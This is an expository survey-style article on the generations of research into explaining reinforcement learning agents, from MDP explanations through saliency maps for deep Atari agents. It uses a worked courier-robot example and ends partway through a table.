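# Generations of Research on Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents

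## What there is to explain in a learning agent, and what a generation of research is

Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is research on making the behaviour of agents trained by reinforcement learning understandable to people. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions. It tries actions, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and comes to favour the actions that have brought the most reward. Engineers have trained agents to play Go and video games, control robots and cut the energy use of data centres. Because no one wrote the agent's rules by hand, people cannot simply look up why it acts as it does. Some XRL researchers try to work out the reasons after training, while others train agents whose rules a person can read from the start.

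Explanation is an old concern in AI, but *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the identity of today's explainable AI to a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. It also notes that many early advances concerned single decisions, such as a neural network's label for a picture. An agent, by contrast, makes a series of decisions. Each action changes the situation in which it takes the next one, and the reason for an action may lie ten steps ahead. A tool made for picture labels can show which parts of the input swayed an agent towards an action but, as Baier and colleagues note, not what the action contributes to the agent's long-term objective or how the agent would handle the consequences.

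### The robot at the junction

Researchers usually describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ.

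The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. A policy may fix one action per state, or it may give each action a probability. To compare actions, researchers use the Q-value, which is the discounted total reward to be expected from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the action itself, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. E is the average over all possible random outcomes.

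A courier robot stands at a junction with a parcel. The road to the left is icy and reaches the customer's door in one move. There is a 20% chance that the robot is damaged on that move, but it can still deliver the parcel. The road to the right is dry and takes two moves. Each move gives a reward of −1, damage adds a further −10, and handing over the parcel on the step after arrival gives +10. The discount factor is 0.8.

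On the left road, the move subtracts 1 and the damage subtracts 2 on average (20% of 10). The delivery comes one step later, so its reward of 10 is discounted to 8. That gives Q(left) = 8 − 1 − 2 = 5.0. On the right road, the first move subtracts 1 and the second, discounted once, subtracts 0.8. The delivery comes two steps later, so its reward is discounted to 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4, and Q(right) = 6.4 − 1.8 = 4.6. A robot that picks the action with the higher Q-value turns left.

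Two features of this calculation matter for explaining it. The Q-value of 5.0 is an average that no single trip over the ice yields, since four trips in five yield 7 and the fifth yields −3. The result also depends on the discount factor, which has nothing to do with ice or parcels. If the discount factor is 0.9 rather than 0.8, the left road is worth 6.0 and the right road 6.2, so the same robot goes right instead.

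So far the probabilities were known, and the Q-values followed by arithmetic. In reinforcement learning proper the agent doesn't have the probabilities. It has to act and see what happens. Q-learning, a classic method for this, keeps a table with one estimate for every pair of state and action, and corrects an entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The bracket is the difference between the step's new estimated worth (the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′) and the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the new figure. After enough crossings, and with a learning rate that shrinks over time, the robot's table will hold values close to 5.0 and 4.6. It won't hold the 20%, because the robot averages over good and bad crossings without storing how often the bad ones occur. Even a simple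 learning agent therefore gives an explainer less information than a planner that computes from a known model.

Deep reinforcement learning also removed the table. A robot that sees the junction through a camera has far too many possible states to list in a table, so engineers train a neural network to approximate the values or the policy. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives two standard examples. Deep Q-Network (DQN), from 2015, uses a network to approximate the Q-function. Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic (A3C), from 2016, learns a policy together with an estimate of how good each state is. For a given camera picture, a DQN could still output the Q-values 5.0 and 4.6. A3C would output a probability of turning left and a single value for the junction, without a separate Q-value for either road. In both cases, the same large set of weights produces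 the output for every state, so there is no row for the junction that a person could inspect. The network may well have learned something about ice, but that knowledge would be spread across unlabeled weights.

### Why left, what in general, and since when

People who ask for an explanation of the robot may want different things. The customer who watched it slide down the icy road asks why it turned left at the junction. An explanation of a single decision is called a local explanation. A fair one here would be that saving a move slightly outweighs the risk of damage.

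The fleet manager has a thousand junctions to think about and asks how the robot behaves in general. Answering that takes a global explanation, which describes the policy as a whole. Local explanations alone don't provide one. From one left turn, the manager might conclude that the robot always takes the shortest road, that it can't detect ice, or that it weighs risk against time, and each guess gives a different forecast for the next junction. The thing a method sets out to explain is its explanation target. Saulières adds a target between the single action and the whole policy, which is a particular sequence of interactions, such as everything the robot did on Tuesday's round.

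An engineer may ask how the behaviour came about, and the answer can lie entirely in the past. Suppose the robot starts with an estimate of 0 for both roads, has a learning rate of 0.5, and already values standing at the customer's door correctly at 10. The first time it takes the left road, the ice damages it. That step was worth −11 + 0.8 × 10 = −3, so the estimate for the left road drops to −1.5. If the robot then always takes the road with the higher estimate, it goes right, learns over a few trips that this road is worth taking, and never tries the left road again. One unlucky trip has made it settle on the worse road, which is why real learning agents take some actions at random. A local explanation would correctly show that the robot's estimate for the left road is low, but only the training history contains the reason.

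This last question has had less attention. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025), a paper on agents for cyber operations, argues that existing explanation methods are largely applied after training and fail to capture how behaviour emerges during learning. It proposes following the Q-values and their errors through successive phases of training. Baier and colleagues include the agent's decisions and what influenced them, such as training data, but add that the learning algorithm and the environment may also need explaining. The first covers matters such as how the agent explores, and the second includes how engineers turned a task into an MDP. The courier robot's discount factor is part of that second category, so a customer who wants to know why the robot risks the ice could reasonably be told that someone chose a value of 0.8.

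Explanations also differ in when they arise. Post-hoc methods explain an opaque agent after it has been trained. Some depend on a particular kind of policy, such as a DQN, while others treat the agent as a black box and work from its observed behaviour. An intrinsic explanation comes from a policy that people can read directly, such as a short set of rules. If the courier robot chose its moves by the rule "take the ice when it saves a move and the chance of damage is 20% or less", that rule would also be the explanation.

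A post-hoc explanation, unlike an intrinsic one, can lack faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what actually produced the agent's behaviour. Suppose a camera-driven robot trained in a town where a blue sign happened to stand beside every short road, and its network learned to follow blue signs. Someone explains a left turn by saying that the left road is shorter. The road is shorter, and a customer accepts the explanation, but if the sign is moved to the other side, the robot goes right. People's approval is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness. An explanation also has to be understandable. A printout of every weight in the network is perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to understand the robot's behaviour. An intrinsic policy can have the same problem when it grows to thousands of rules. Much of the work in XRL is a search for an acceptable trade-off between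 faithfulness and understandability.

### Generations of explanation

Here, a generation of research is a body of work whose authors broadly agree on what needs explaining, to whom, and how to check that the explanation succeeded. Dates are a secondary criterion. The idea of sorting the history of explanation into generations comes from the wider field of AI. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review written for the DARPA programme, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) found three generations since the 1970s.

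The first generation grew up around expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. The best known is Mycin, which diagnosed infections and recommended antibiotics. A physician could ask such a system why it needed a certain test result, and it would display the rule it was working on, or its current goal, in English. This was easy to do because people had written the rules, but it was less helpful than the system's makers had hoped. For example, one Mycin rule stated that an infected patient who lives in California's San Joaquin Valley may have a fungal infection. Mycin could display the rule, but the program contained no information about how the valley and the fungus were connected. Moore and Swartout, two researchers of the time, called the underlying error the "recap as explanation" myth, the belief that playing back a program's steps amounts to explaining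 them.

Physicians cared about explanation. Mueller and colleagues cite a ranking of fifteen desired abilities for diagnostic systems in which explaining decisions to physicians came first and never making a wrong diagnosis came fourteenth. Mycin's failure in the clinic shouldn't all be attributed to its explanations, though. Mueller and colleagues also mention that the wards had no computer terminals, someone had to type in all patient data by hand, and a consultation took twenty minutes.

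From the mid-1980s, a second generation of research focused on the person receiving the explanation. Many of its systems were tutors. GUIDON reused Mycin's rules to teach medical students, and inferred which rules a student was failing to consider from the data the student asked for and the hypotheses the student offered. Researchers also built models of what a user already knew and studied contrastive questions, which ask why the system chose one thing over another. SHERLOCK, a tutor for finding faults in electronic circuits, enabled apprentices with three years' experience to outperform technicians with ten years or more, and about 25 hours with it matched four years on the job. However, this result concerns training people in a craft, which is an easier test than getting them to understand unfamiliar software.

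Interest in explanation faded along with expert systems for roughly two decades from the early 1990s, a period the review calls the "Explainability Winter". The third generation began in the mid-2010s with deep neural networks, whose developers often didn't know how they worked. According to Mueller and colleagues, it resembled the first generation more than the second. Its researchers again tried to expose the system's inner workings, mostly for other researchers, but they no longer had handwritten rules to translate. The review therefore predicted that builders of third-generation systems would have to relearn many of the old lessons: that an account of one case doesn't convey how a system works in general, that the user's goals and prior knowledge matter, and that people want to hear about the alternatives.

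This was a forecast by analogy, made in February 2019, and the history of XRL is a fair test of it. But the generations of XRL can't be the same three. The review mentions reinforcement learning only briefly, as one of several fields that followed expert systems, and the first explanations for MDPs appeared in the middle of the winter it describes. The review classifies one of them, from 2009, under probabilistic reasoning.

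XRL researchers have not agreed on how to divide their field into generations or on a taxonomy of methods. The four generations below are an ordering made for this report. They overlap in time, and the later ones did not replace the earlier ones.

| Generation | What needs explaining | To whom | How researchers check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2000s to 2017: computing from a known model | The action that an MDP solver recommends | The person who has to follow or reject the advice | Does the explanation follow from the model's own numbers? |
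| Second, about 2015 to 2020: tools from supervised learning | The output of a deep network, or its policy rewritten in simpler form | Mostly other researchers and developers | Does the picture look right? Does the simpler policy act like the network? |
| Third, about 2018 to 2023: explanations made for sequences and for users | Behaviour over time, and the choice between alternatives | People without training in machine learning | Can people predict the agent, or judge it better, after the explanation? |
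| Fourth, from 2020 and mostly since 2023: internal mechanisms and natural language | What the network computes on the way to an action, and the reasons an agent gives in words | Researchers and people who supervise agents | Does changing the supposed cause change the behaviour? |

### Work that doesn't fit

Any such table makes the work look more neatly divided than it is. The 2019 review had the same problem. It credits contrastive explanation to the second generation, but Mycin could already answer questions of the form "Why didn't you conclude Y?".

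The most awkward case for XRL is relational reinforcement learning, which dates from 2001. In an ordinary table, each state is a separate row, and nothing learned about one row carries over to another. Relational reinforcement learning instead describes states in first-order logic, as objects and the relations between them. The usual test bed is the blocks world, in which an agent restacks toy blocks. A state is a set of statements such as "block a is on block b", and an action moves a block. The agent doesn't know beforehand what its actions do, but it can then learn a rule such as "move any block that has nothing on top of it to the table", which applies whether there are three blocks or thirty. The blocks world is still used, for example in *Answer-Set-Programming-based Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the agent receives a reward of 99 for getting all three blocks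 stacked in ascending order and −1 for every other step.

By the definition above, relational reinforcement learning belongs to no generation of explanation, even though a person can read its policies, as with the readable policies of the second generation. Its inventors wanted agents that could apply what they had learned to new goals and larger problems. Nobody asked who should be able to understand the rules or checked whether they could. VUB's *explainableRL research position* (2023), a project outline from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, later called the method interpretable "by design" but added that it never scaled up, because it needs an enormous number of trials to learn from.

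The same technique properly enters the history in 2019, with a different purpose. *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* places itself in the relational line and presents readable policies in logic as a main advantage. It learns them with a method that lets a neural network's training procedure search for logical rules. The paper also notes that the designers of most earlier relational agents supplied some of the vocabulary, such as a predicate that counts the blocks. This makes the older readability less impressive, since people had put in part of what could be read in those policies. Relations also don't guarantee readability. The paper contrasts its own rules with a 2018 agent that reasoned over relations between objects inside a graph-based neural model, and calls that agent's policy "not fully explainable".

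Hierarchical reinforcement learning raises the same problem on a larger scale. One policy picks among subtasks and other policies carry them out, as if the courier robot first decided to cross the river and then worked out the individual moves. Engineers devised this to make agents perform and generalise better, but it also helps people understand them, since someone who can see the current subtask understands much more about the agent than someone who sees only the moves. Saulières counts twenty such works in his survey of explanation methods, of which only twelve set out to make the policy interpretable. Sorting by the three questions separates works that sorting by technique would group together, so a paper from 2001 and one from 2019 can fall on different sides of the line even if they use nearly the same logic. A drawback is that this history includes some of the most readable agents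 ever built only as forerunners.

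## The first generation: explanations computed from a known model

Researchers first explained sequential decisions in settings where someone had written down the whole MDP. A computer solved the MDP and recommended an action, and a person had to decide whether to follow the advice. The explanation had to justify the advice by using the model's numbers to show that the recommended action was the best available.

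Mycin could display the rules behind a conclusion, but an MDP has no such rules. A solver compares the long-term value of every action, and a full trace of that calculation would be enormous. Khan, Poupart and Black add in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies* that experts would have little use for the trace, because it would consist of standard steps, such as maximising expected utility, that nobody needs to check. Experts do need to check the input, since a wrong probability or badly chosen reward produces bad advice however well the solver works. An explanation should therefore highlight the parts of the input that led to the recommendation.

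### One relevant variable

*Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues, 2008) was an early attempt, designed for training power-plant operators. In an emergency, an operator has to take in a great deal of information and quickly find the source of the problem. The training assistant worked out the right action using a factored Markov decision process (MDP), which describes each state by the values of named variables, such as a pressure or a water level, instead of giving every state its own number. When a trainee chose a different action, the assistant displayed an explanation built around a single "relevant variable".

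In the first version, from 2007, an expert chose the relevant variable for each action. Later versions chose it automatically. According to *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), they selected the variable based on how much it contributed, in terms of utility, to the policy's choice of that action.

An explanation that names one variable is easy to take in during an emergency, but it can't justify a decision that involves a trade-off. For the courier robot, the assistant would presumably pick the distance to the customer's door, which the left road shortens most. If the chance of damage rises from 20% to 30%, that distance stays the same, but the left road is worth only 4.0 and the dry road, at 4.6, becomes the better choice. Khan, Poupart and Black raised a similar objection and added that the method covers an action's effects only one step ahead.

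### Minimal sufficient explanations

Their own method starts by rearranging the value of a policy. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, write it as

V(s₀) = Σ λ(s) · r(s)

Here r(s) is the reward in state s, and λ(s) is the expected number of visits to s, starting from s₀, where a visit t steps from now counts as γᵗ of a visit. On the left road the robot delivers the parcel once, one step after the move, so the delivery counts as 0.8 of a visit. Multiplied by the reward of 10, this gives the same 8 points as before. Written this way, the value can be explained by how often something happens, which a person can understand without knowing any utility theory.

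A sum over millions of states is still unreadable, so the method groups all states that give the same reward. If there are several kinds of reward, each gets its own groups. Each group becomes one term, which can fill one of three sentence templates. The simplest template is that an action is likely to lead to a certain outcome about λ times. The other two add that this frequency is higher (or lower) than for any other action, or as high (or low) as for any other action. The original software used "higher" only when the frequency was at least twice that of the next-highest action.

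The remaining problem is which sentences to show. A bad action can also have the highest chance of reaching something good, so one favourable sentence proves nothing. Khan and colleagues call an explanation sufficient if its terms alone prove that the recommended action is best, and minimal if no smaller set of terms would do. To test a set of terms E, the method assumes the worst about everything left out:

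V(E) = Σ (terms in E) λᵢ · rᵢ + Σ (terms not in E) λⱼ · r_min

Each r_min is the lowest value that kind of reward can take. The set is sufficient if V(E) is higher than the Q-value of every other action. To find the smallest sufficient set, the method ranks the terms by gain, the difference between including and omitting each one, and adds them in descending order until the set is sufficient.

The junction has three kinds of reward, for moving, damage and delivery, and each is either zero or not. That makes six terms. Suppose the robot waits at the door after the delivery without any further reward. Its discounted steps then add up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. For the left road, the terms are:

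| Outcome | λ | Reward | Value if included | Value if left out | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | −48 | 48 |
| Delivery | 0.8 | +10 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| No move | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| Damage | 0.2 | −10 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Move | 1.0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| No delivery | 4.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is −55 with every term left out. Including "no damage" raises it to −7, adding "delivery" raises it to 1, and adding "no move" raises it to 5.0. The dry road is worth 4.6, which only the last total exceeds, so the explanation needs all three sentences. If the dry road were worth less than 1, the first two would be enough.

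Khan and colleagues show that, under the worst-case rule, the explanation stays the same when the designer of the MDP adds a constant to all rewards or multiplies them by a positive number. These changes don't affect which action is best either, so when the explanation does change, the designer can look for a real change in the model.

But under this rule, the worst outcome of each kind never appears in the explanation, because its gain is always zero. The customer would read that the robot avoids damage about 4.8 times, and might well take 4.8 out of 5 to mean a 4% risk. The actual risk on the ice is 20%, but it looks smaller because all the time spent waiting at the door counts as time without damage. Khan and colleagues recognise that discounted frequencies can look strange, and suggest imagining that, with γ = 0.8, the whole process has a 20% chance of ending at each step. This is mathematically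 correct, but it probably wouldn't help a customer.

### Course advice and handwashing

Khan and colleagues tested the method on two MDPs. One was for advising computer science students at the University of Waterloo on which pair of elective courses to take next. Students had to pass six electives in three terms and cover three subject areas. The researchers took the transition probabilities from the records of 14,000 undergraduates. The other MDP was for prompting people with dementia through the steps of handwashing, and its explanations were for a caregiver who wanted to check that a prompt made sense.

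The explanations were short. In the course domain, one sentence was enough for 134 of 182 starting states, and the rest needed two. A typical explanation stated that taking two particular courses would lead to six completed electives by the final term about 0.86 times, and that no other choice would do so more often. The handwashing MDP had up to 19 terms, but no explanation needed more than six. As at the junction, explanations tended to be longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best. In the course domain, the second-best action was worth on average 46% as much as the best in states where one sentence was enough, and 81% as much in states that needed two.

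The course MDP had 117.4 million states, but once the policy was known, an explanation took about a second on a laptop of the time. In the worst case, the computation grows with the cube of the number of states. The researchers avoided this by using decision diagrams, which merge states with identical values.

They then showed 37 students five recommendations each, three with explanations computed by the method and two with explanations from human advisors. In 59% of the 111 responses to the computed explanations, students said they understood the explanation without further information, and in 71% they said it had helped with the decision. Students initially disagreed with the recommendation in 26 cases and changed their minds in nine of them. When asked which explanation was most convincing, 57% chose both kinds together, 32% only the advisor's and 11% only the computed one.

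The study is a good test of whether people will accept such explanations. It is a poor test of understanding, because it didn't check whether students could predict the next recommendation or notice a wrong one. Nine students changed their minds, which is evidence that the explanations persuaded them. The most informative result may be that 69% of responses asked for extra information. Most of those students wanted the model to take account of their interests, career plans and the difficulty of the courses. A sufficient explanation couldn't address these requests, because it proves only that an action is best *according to the model*. Many students also asked why the recommended courses were better than the ones they preferred. Khan and colleagues extended the system to fill in the same sentences for the student's own choice, so that students could compare the two.

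### Arguing with the advice, and advice from an unreliable robot

*A Natural Language Argumentation Interface for Explanation Generation in Markov Decision Processes* (Dodson, Mattei and Goldsmith, 2011) presents explanations as arguments, which suits a student who asks "why not the other one?" An explanation of this kind treats the recommendation as a claim and takes its grounds from the model. For the courier robot, the claim would be that it should turn left, on the grounds that the parcel arrives sooner. If someone objects that the road is icy, the model can be used to reply that the ice lowers the score by 2 points on average, while the extra move and later delivery on the dry road lower it by 2.4. Unlike a list of frequencies, this format shows how close the decision is.

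All these methods assume that the agent knows which state it is in. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, argue that this is extremely rare when robots work with people. They used a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent receives only noisy observations and uses them to compute a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. A POMDP gives an explainer more to report, and they wrote sentence templates for each part of it, covering what the sensors detected, how often a sensor fails, how likely an injury is, and how confident the robot is in its assessment.

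Their larger experiment, in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), tested some of these templates in an online simulation. A participant and a robot searched eight buildings in a town. The robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. The participant then chose whether to put on protective gear, which took time. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the team had to start again. One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe.

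The researchers recruited 220 people and analysed data from 202. Each worked with one robot through three missions. Some robots gave only their verdict. Others added the readings of two sensors (a weapons detector and the camera), the readings of three sensors (with a microphone as well), or a confidence level such as 78%. Explanations made no significant difference with the perfect robot. With the faulty one, the averages were:

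| Faulty robot | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |

The two-sensor explanation was true and came directly from the robot's model, but it didn't help. A participant who doubted the camera still couldn't tell whether there was a gunman inside. The microphone solved this because it could pick up a suspicious conversation when the camera detected nothing. A low confidence level also helped, because conflicting sensor readings reduced the robot's confidence when it was likely to be wrong. An explanation's usefulness therefore depended on whether it helped people make the decision they faced.

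The effect on successful missions is large, but there are reasons for caution. The researchers added the three-sensor and confidence versions in a second round, after the two-sensor version had made little difference, and also removed a sentence about the protective gear. All 18 people with incomplete data were in groups that received explanations, so the most impatient participants may have dropped out of those groups only.

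Trust is also harder to interpret than performance. The faulty robot with a confidence level scored 6.15 for trust, close to the 6.39 that the perfect robot scored without explanations. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because its explanations made it more useful. They were concerned, though, that people who saw only a confidence level felt they understood how the robot made decisions, even though they had been told nothing about that and could not have worked out that the camera was broken. Self-ratings are evidently not a good substitute for testing understanding, since in the trust-calibration paper's overlapping data they correlated strongly with trust (0.71) but only weakly with successful missions (0.18).

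### From written models to observed controllers

By 2017, many robots ran on controllers that were not derived from a written MDP. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) introduced a method for describing such controllers from their behaviour. The method works for hand-coded controllers and for those learned through tabular or deep reinforcement learning.

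A programmer first supplies a vocabulary of action names and predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on the robot's state, each with an English phrase attached. The system then observes the controller running and records which predicates are true when the controller takes each action. A user can ask three kinds of question: when the robot takes an action, what it does under certain conditions, and why it didn't take a particular action.

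Suppose the courier robot's programmer has labelled three predicates: "the left road saves a move", "the ice is light" and "it is dark". They can be true or false in eight combinations, and the records show that the robot turns left in two of them:

- saves a move, light ice, dark
- saves a move, light ice, not dark

To answer a question about when the robot turns left, the system looks for the shortest expression that is true in the two cases where it does and false in the other six. It finds this expression by logical minimisation, a technique that engineers also use to simplify circuits. Darkness makes no difference, so the expression omits it, and the answer is "I turn left when the left road saves a move and the ice is light." If someone asks at another junction why the robot didn't turn left, the system compares the current state with that expression and reports the part that fails,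 for example that the ice isn't light.

Hayes and Shah tried the method in discrete, continuous and multi-agent settings and compared its descriptions with those of experts. They presented it as a way for non-experts to diagnose faults. The method doesn't need access to a controller's internals, so it could be applied to a neural network as easily as to a table.

In exchange, this approach gives up justifying the robot's actions. The answer describes when the robot turns left, but it doesn't show that turning left is best, and it doesn't include the 5.0 or the 4.6. The answer also depends on which predicates the programmer defined. If the robot follows blue signs but no predicate covers signs, the system will explain the robot's behavior in terms of ice and distance.

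### What a learning agent lacks

First-generation researchers tied explanations to long-term value and tested some of them on people, which much of the work on deep agents in the following years did not do. Baier and colleagues note that explanations of MDP policies, such as those of Khan and colleagues, could in theory be adapted to reinforcement learning. In practice, three requirements hindered this.

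The most basic requirement is the model. Computing λ needs the transition probabilities, which a Q-learning robot doesn't store, so the robot can't split its value of 5.0 for the left road into parts for the delivery, the damage and the move. Khan and colleagues listed problems with unknown probabilities and rewards as future work. Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018) remark in *Is It My Looks?* that a robot becomes more opaque when it can learn.

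The methods also need variables with meaningful names. "CoursesCompleted = 6" is readable because a designer chose the variable and its name, whereas "pixel 4,017 = 0.3" explains nothing. The choice of variables also affects how large a problem the methods can handle. A course MDP with 117.4 million states was manageable because it had few variables, which allowed the software to merge most of the states. A black-and-white picture of only ten by ten pixels can take about 10³⁰ forms, with no comparable structure to exploit, and a deep Q-network that plays from the screen faces far more.

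Researchers have nevertheless continued to explain known models. Baier and colleagues review planning work that includes explanations comparing a plan with the one a user would have preferred, and explanations correcting a user's mistaken idea of the task. Others have applied formal definitions of cause to MDPs. Around 2019, researchers revived the minimal sufficient explanation for agents that learn a separate value for each kind of reward.

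## The second generation: finding the inputs that drive a deep agent

The deep Q-network (DQN) of 2015 learned to play dozens of Atari video games from screen pixels, far better than earlier programs. It takes the last few frames of the game, passes them through several layers of artificial neurons and outputs one Q-value per action. It has neither the known model nor the named variables that first-generation explanations relied on.

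Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, give the quantity that training has to make as small as possible:

(r + γ max Q_target(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

This is the square of the bracketed term in the Q-learning rule. To keep training stable, the program stores its past steps and learns from them, and it computes Q_target with an older copy of the network, which it refreshes at intervals. It also clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1 so that the same settings work for games with very different scores.

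Clipping rewards can change an agent's behaviour in ways that no picture shows. For the courier robot, it would turn the +10 for a delivery into +1 and the −11 for a damaging slide into −1, which is also the reward for any other move. The left road would then be worth −1 + 0.8 = −0.2 and the right road −1 − 0.8 + 0.64 = −1.16, no matter how dangerous the ice is. In Pacman, where a rare bonus box is worth 100 points, Zahavy and colleagues found that their DQN gave states with a visible box a lower value than other states, which they attributed to clipping.

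Most researchers nevertheless began with the image, because tools for explaining image classifiers already existed. These tools needed few changes, since a game frame is an image and an agent's action can take the place of a classifier's label. Funding was also available. DARPA, whose explainable AI programme did much to shape the wider field, funded *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* by Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), one of the central papers on Atari agents.

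### Sorting the network's internal states

The DQN paper included a plot made with t-SNE, a technique that places points with hundreds of coordinates in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. *An Atari Model Zoo* (2018) notes that research on deep agents often includes such plots.

Zahavy and colleagues built a method around the plot. They let a trained DQN play and recorded the activity of the 512 neurons in its last hidden layer for 120,000 game states. They compressed each set of 512 numbers to 50 and used t-SNE to place each state on the plot. Then they coloured the points by features extracted by hand, such as the position of the ball or the number of bricks left, and looked for clusters whose states had something in common.

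In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball gets above the bricks and destroys them from behind. Three of the clusters contained states in which the agent was digging a tunnel on the left, and once the agent entered these clusters, it didn't leave until the tunnel was finished. Another cluster came from a bug in the game software that lets the ball slip through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states high values, like those with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues took this as evidence that the network groups states by what happens next and not only by how they look.

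The map also helped find faults in the agent. In Seaquest, a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. The DQN scored about 5,000 points, while human experts scored about 100,000. The map's clusters separated states with a diver on board from states without one, but the DQN didn't assign a higher value to having a diver on board. The agent could evidently tell the two situations apart but hadn't learned that divers are worth collecting.

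All of this depended on an expert who could choose the features and interpret the clusters. Greydanus and colleagues objected that people without a machine learning background can't learn anything from t-SNE clusters, and that the analysis doesn't show which parts of the screen influence a decision. *An Atari Model Zoo* adds that each plot covers a single agent, so it isn't clear how to compare two agents this way.

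### Blurring a patch and measuring the change

A saliency map marks the parts of the input that most affect the output. The earliest ones for deep agents used the gradient, which is how much the output would change if one pixel changed very slightly. Greydanus and colleagues found these maps hard to read, and suspected that the gradient often points towards images that could never occur in the game. They instead blurred a small patch of the screen, which removes some of the information about where things are without adding a new object. Covering the patch with a grey square would add an edge and a colour.

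The procedure for one frame I is as follows.

1. Make a blurred copy A of the frame.
2. Pick a point, and blend the copy into the frame around it: I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M. The mask M is close to 1 at the point and fades to 0 with distance.
3. Run the network on I and on I′, and compute the score of the point: S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖².
4. Move to another point and repeat.

Here π is the list of raw scores from which the network calculates the probability of each action, and the double bars mean that the squared differences are summed over all actions. Greydanus and colleagues used every fifth pixel in each direction, or 256 points for an 80-by-80 frame. They trained their agents with A3C, which also estimates the value of each state, so they made a second map from half the squared change in that value.

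In Pong, the agent won over 95% of its games, often with a shot that the built-in opponent couldn't return. The researchers had assumed from watching it play that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But before the shot, the saliency map highlighted almost nothing except the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that works because this opponent is fully predictable. In Space Invaders, the map highlighted single aliens before the agent shot at them, which suggested that it was aiming at individual targets and not firing indiscriminately at a group.

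They also applied the method to copies of each agent saved every ten million frames of training, one of the few early attempts to study how a behaviour developed. Half-trained Space Invaders agents seemed to fire upwards without aiming. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the agents played badly, the maps highlighted corridors but not ghosts. This led the researchers to examine the rewards, and they noticed that being caught by a ghost carried no penalty.

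None of these readings can be checked against a known right answer, so the paper's most valuable experiment is one in which the researchers planted a cause for the agents' moves. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded the move a strong expert agent would make. They trained one group of agents to imitate the expert with these hints, and a control group with random values in the same pixels. All agents reached or passed human scores, and the researchers couldn't tell the groups apart by how they played. But the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, because they highlighted the hint pixels for the agents that relied on them.

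They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency and then with it. The number who judged the control agent's strategy more robust rose from 11 to 18, and 21 correctly identified the hint pixels as the other agent's main source of information. Every student saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may have come from a second viewing. The hint was also easy to find because it was a small patch in a fixed place with no other function. Still, the robot that follows blue signs in the earlier example has the same kind of fault, and a saliency map could well expose it.

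### Features that matter for one particular move

The squared difference adds up the changes for all actions, including those the agent didn't take. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows why this is a problem with a chess position in which the engine Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the trap, but removing it makes every white move much worse, so the older methods highlight it. They also highlight a black pawn whose removal makes another bishop move more attractive but leaves the trap as good as before.

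Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), has one term for each problem. For specificity, it converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a)

Here â is the chosen action, and Δp is its share in the original state minus its share after the feature is removed. If removing the feature lowers all Q-values by the same amount, as with the white queen, the shares stay the same and Δp is zero.

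For relevance, SARFA calculates the shares of the remaining actions among themselves, before and after the removal. It measures how far the two sets of shares differ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when they are identical, and converts it into K = 1/(1 + D). K is 1 if the other actions keep their relative standing, and approaches 0 as the removal reshuffles them. The saliency of the feature is the harmonic mean of the two terms:

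S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A harmonic mean is low whenever either term is low. With Δp = 0.4 and K = 1, S is 0.57. If the removal also disrupts the other actions and K falls to 0.2, S drops to 0.27.

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 club-level players, with or without a saliency map for the position. In the table, the map by Iyer and colleagues uses the raw change in the chosen action's Q-value.

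| | No map | SARFA | Greydanus and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
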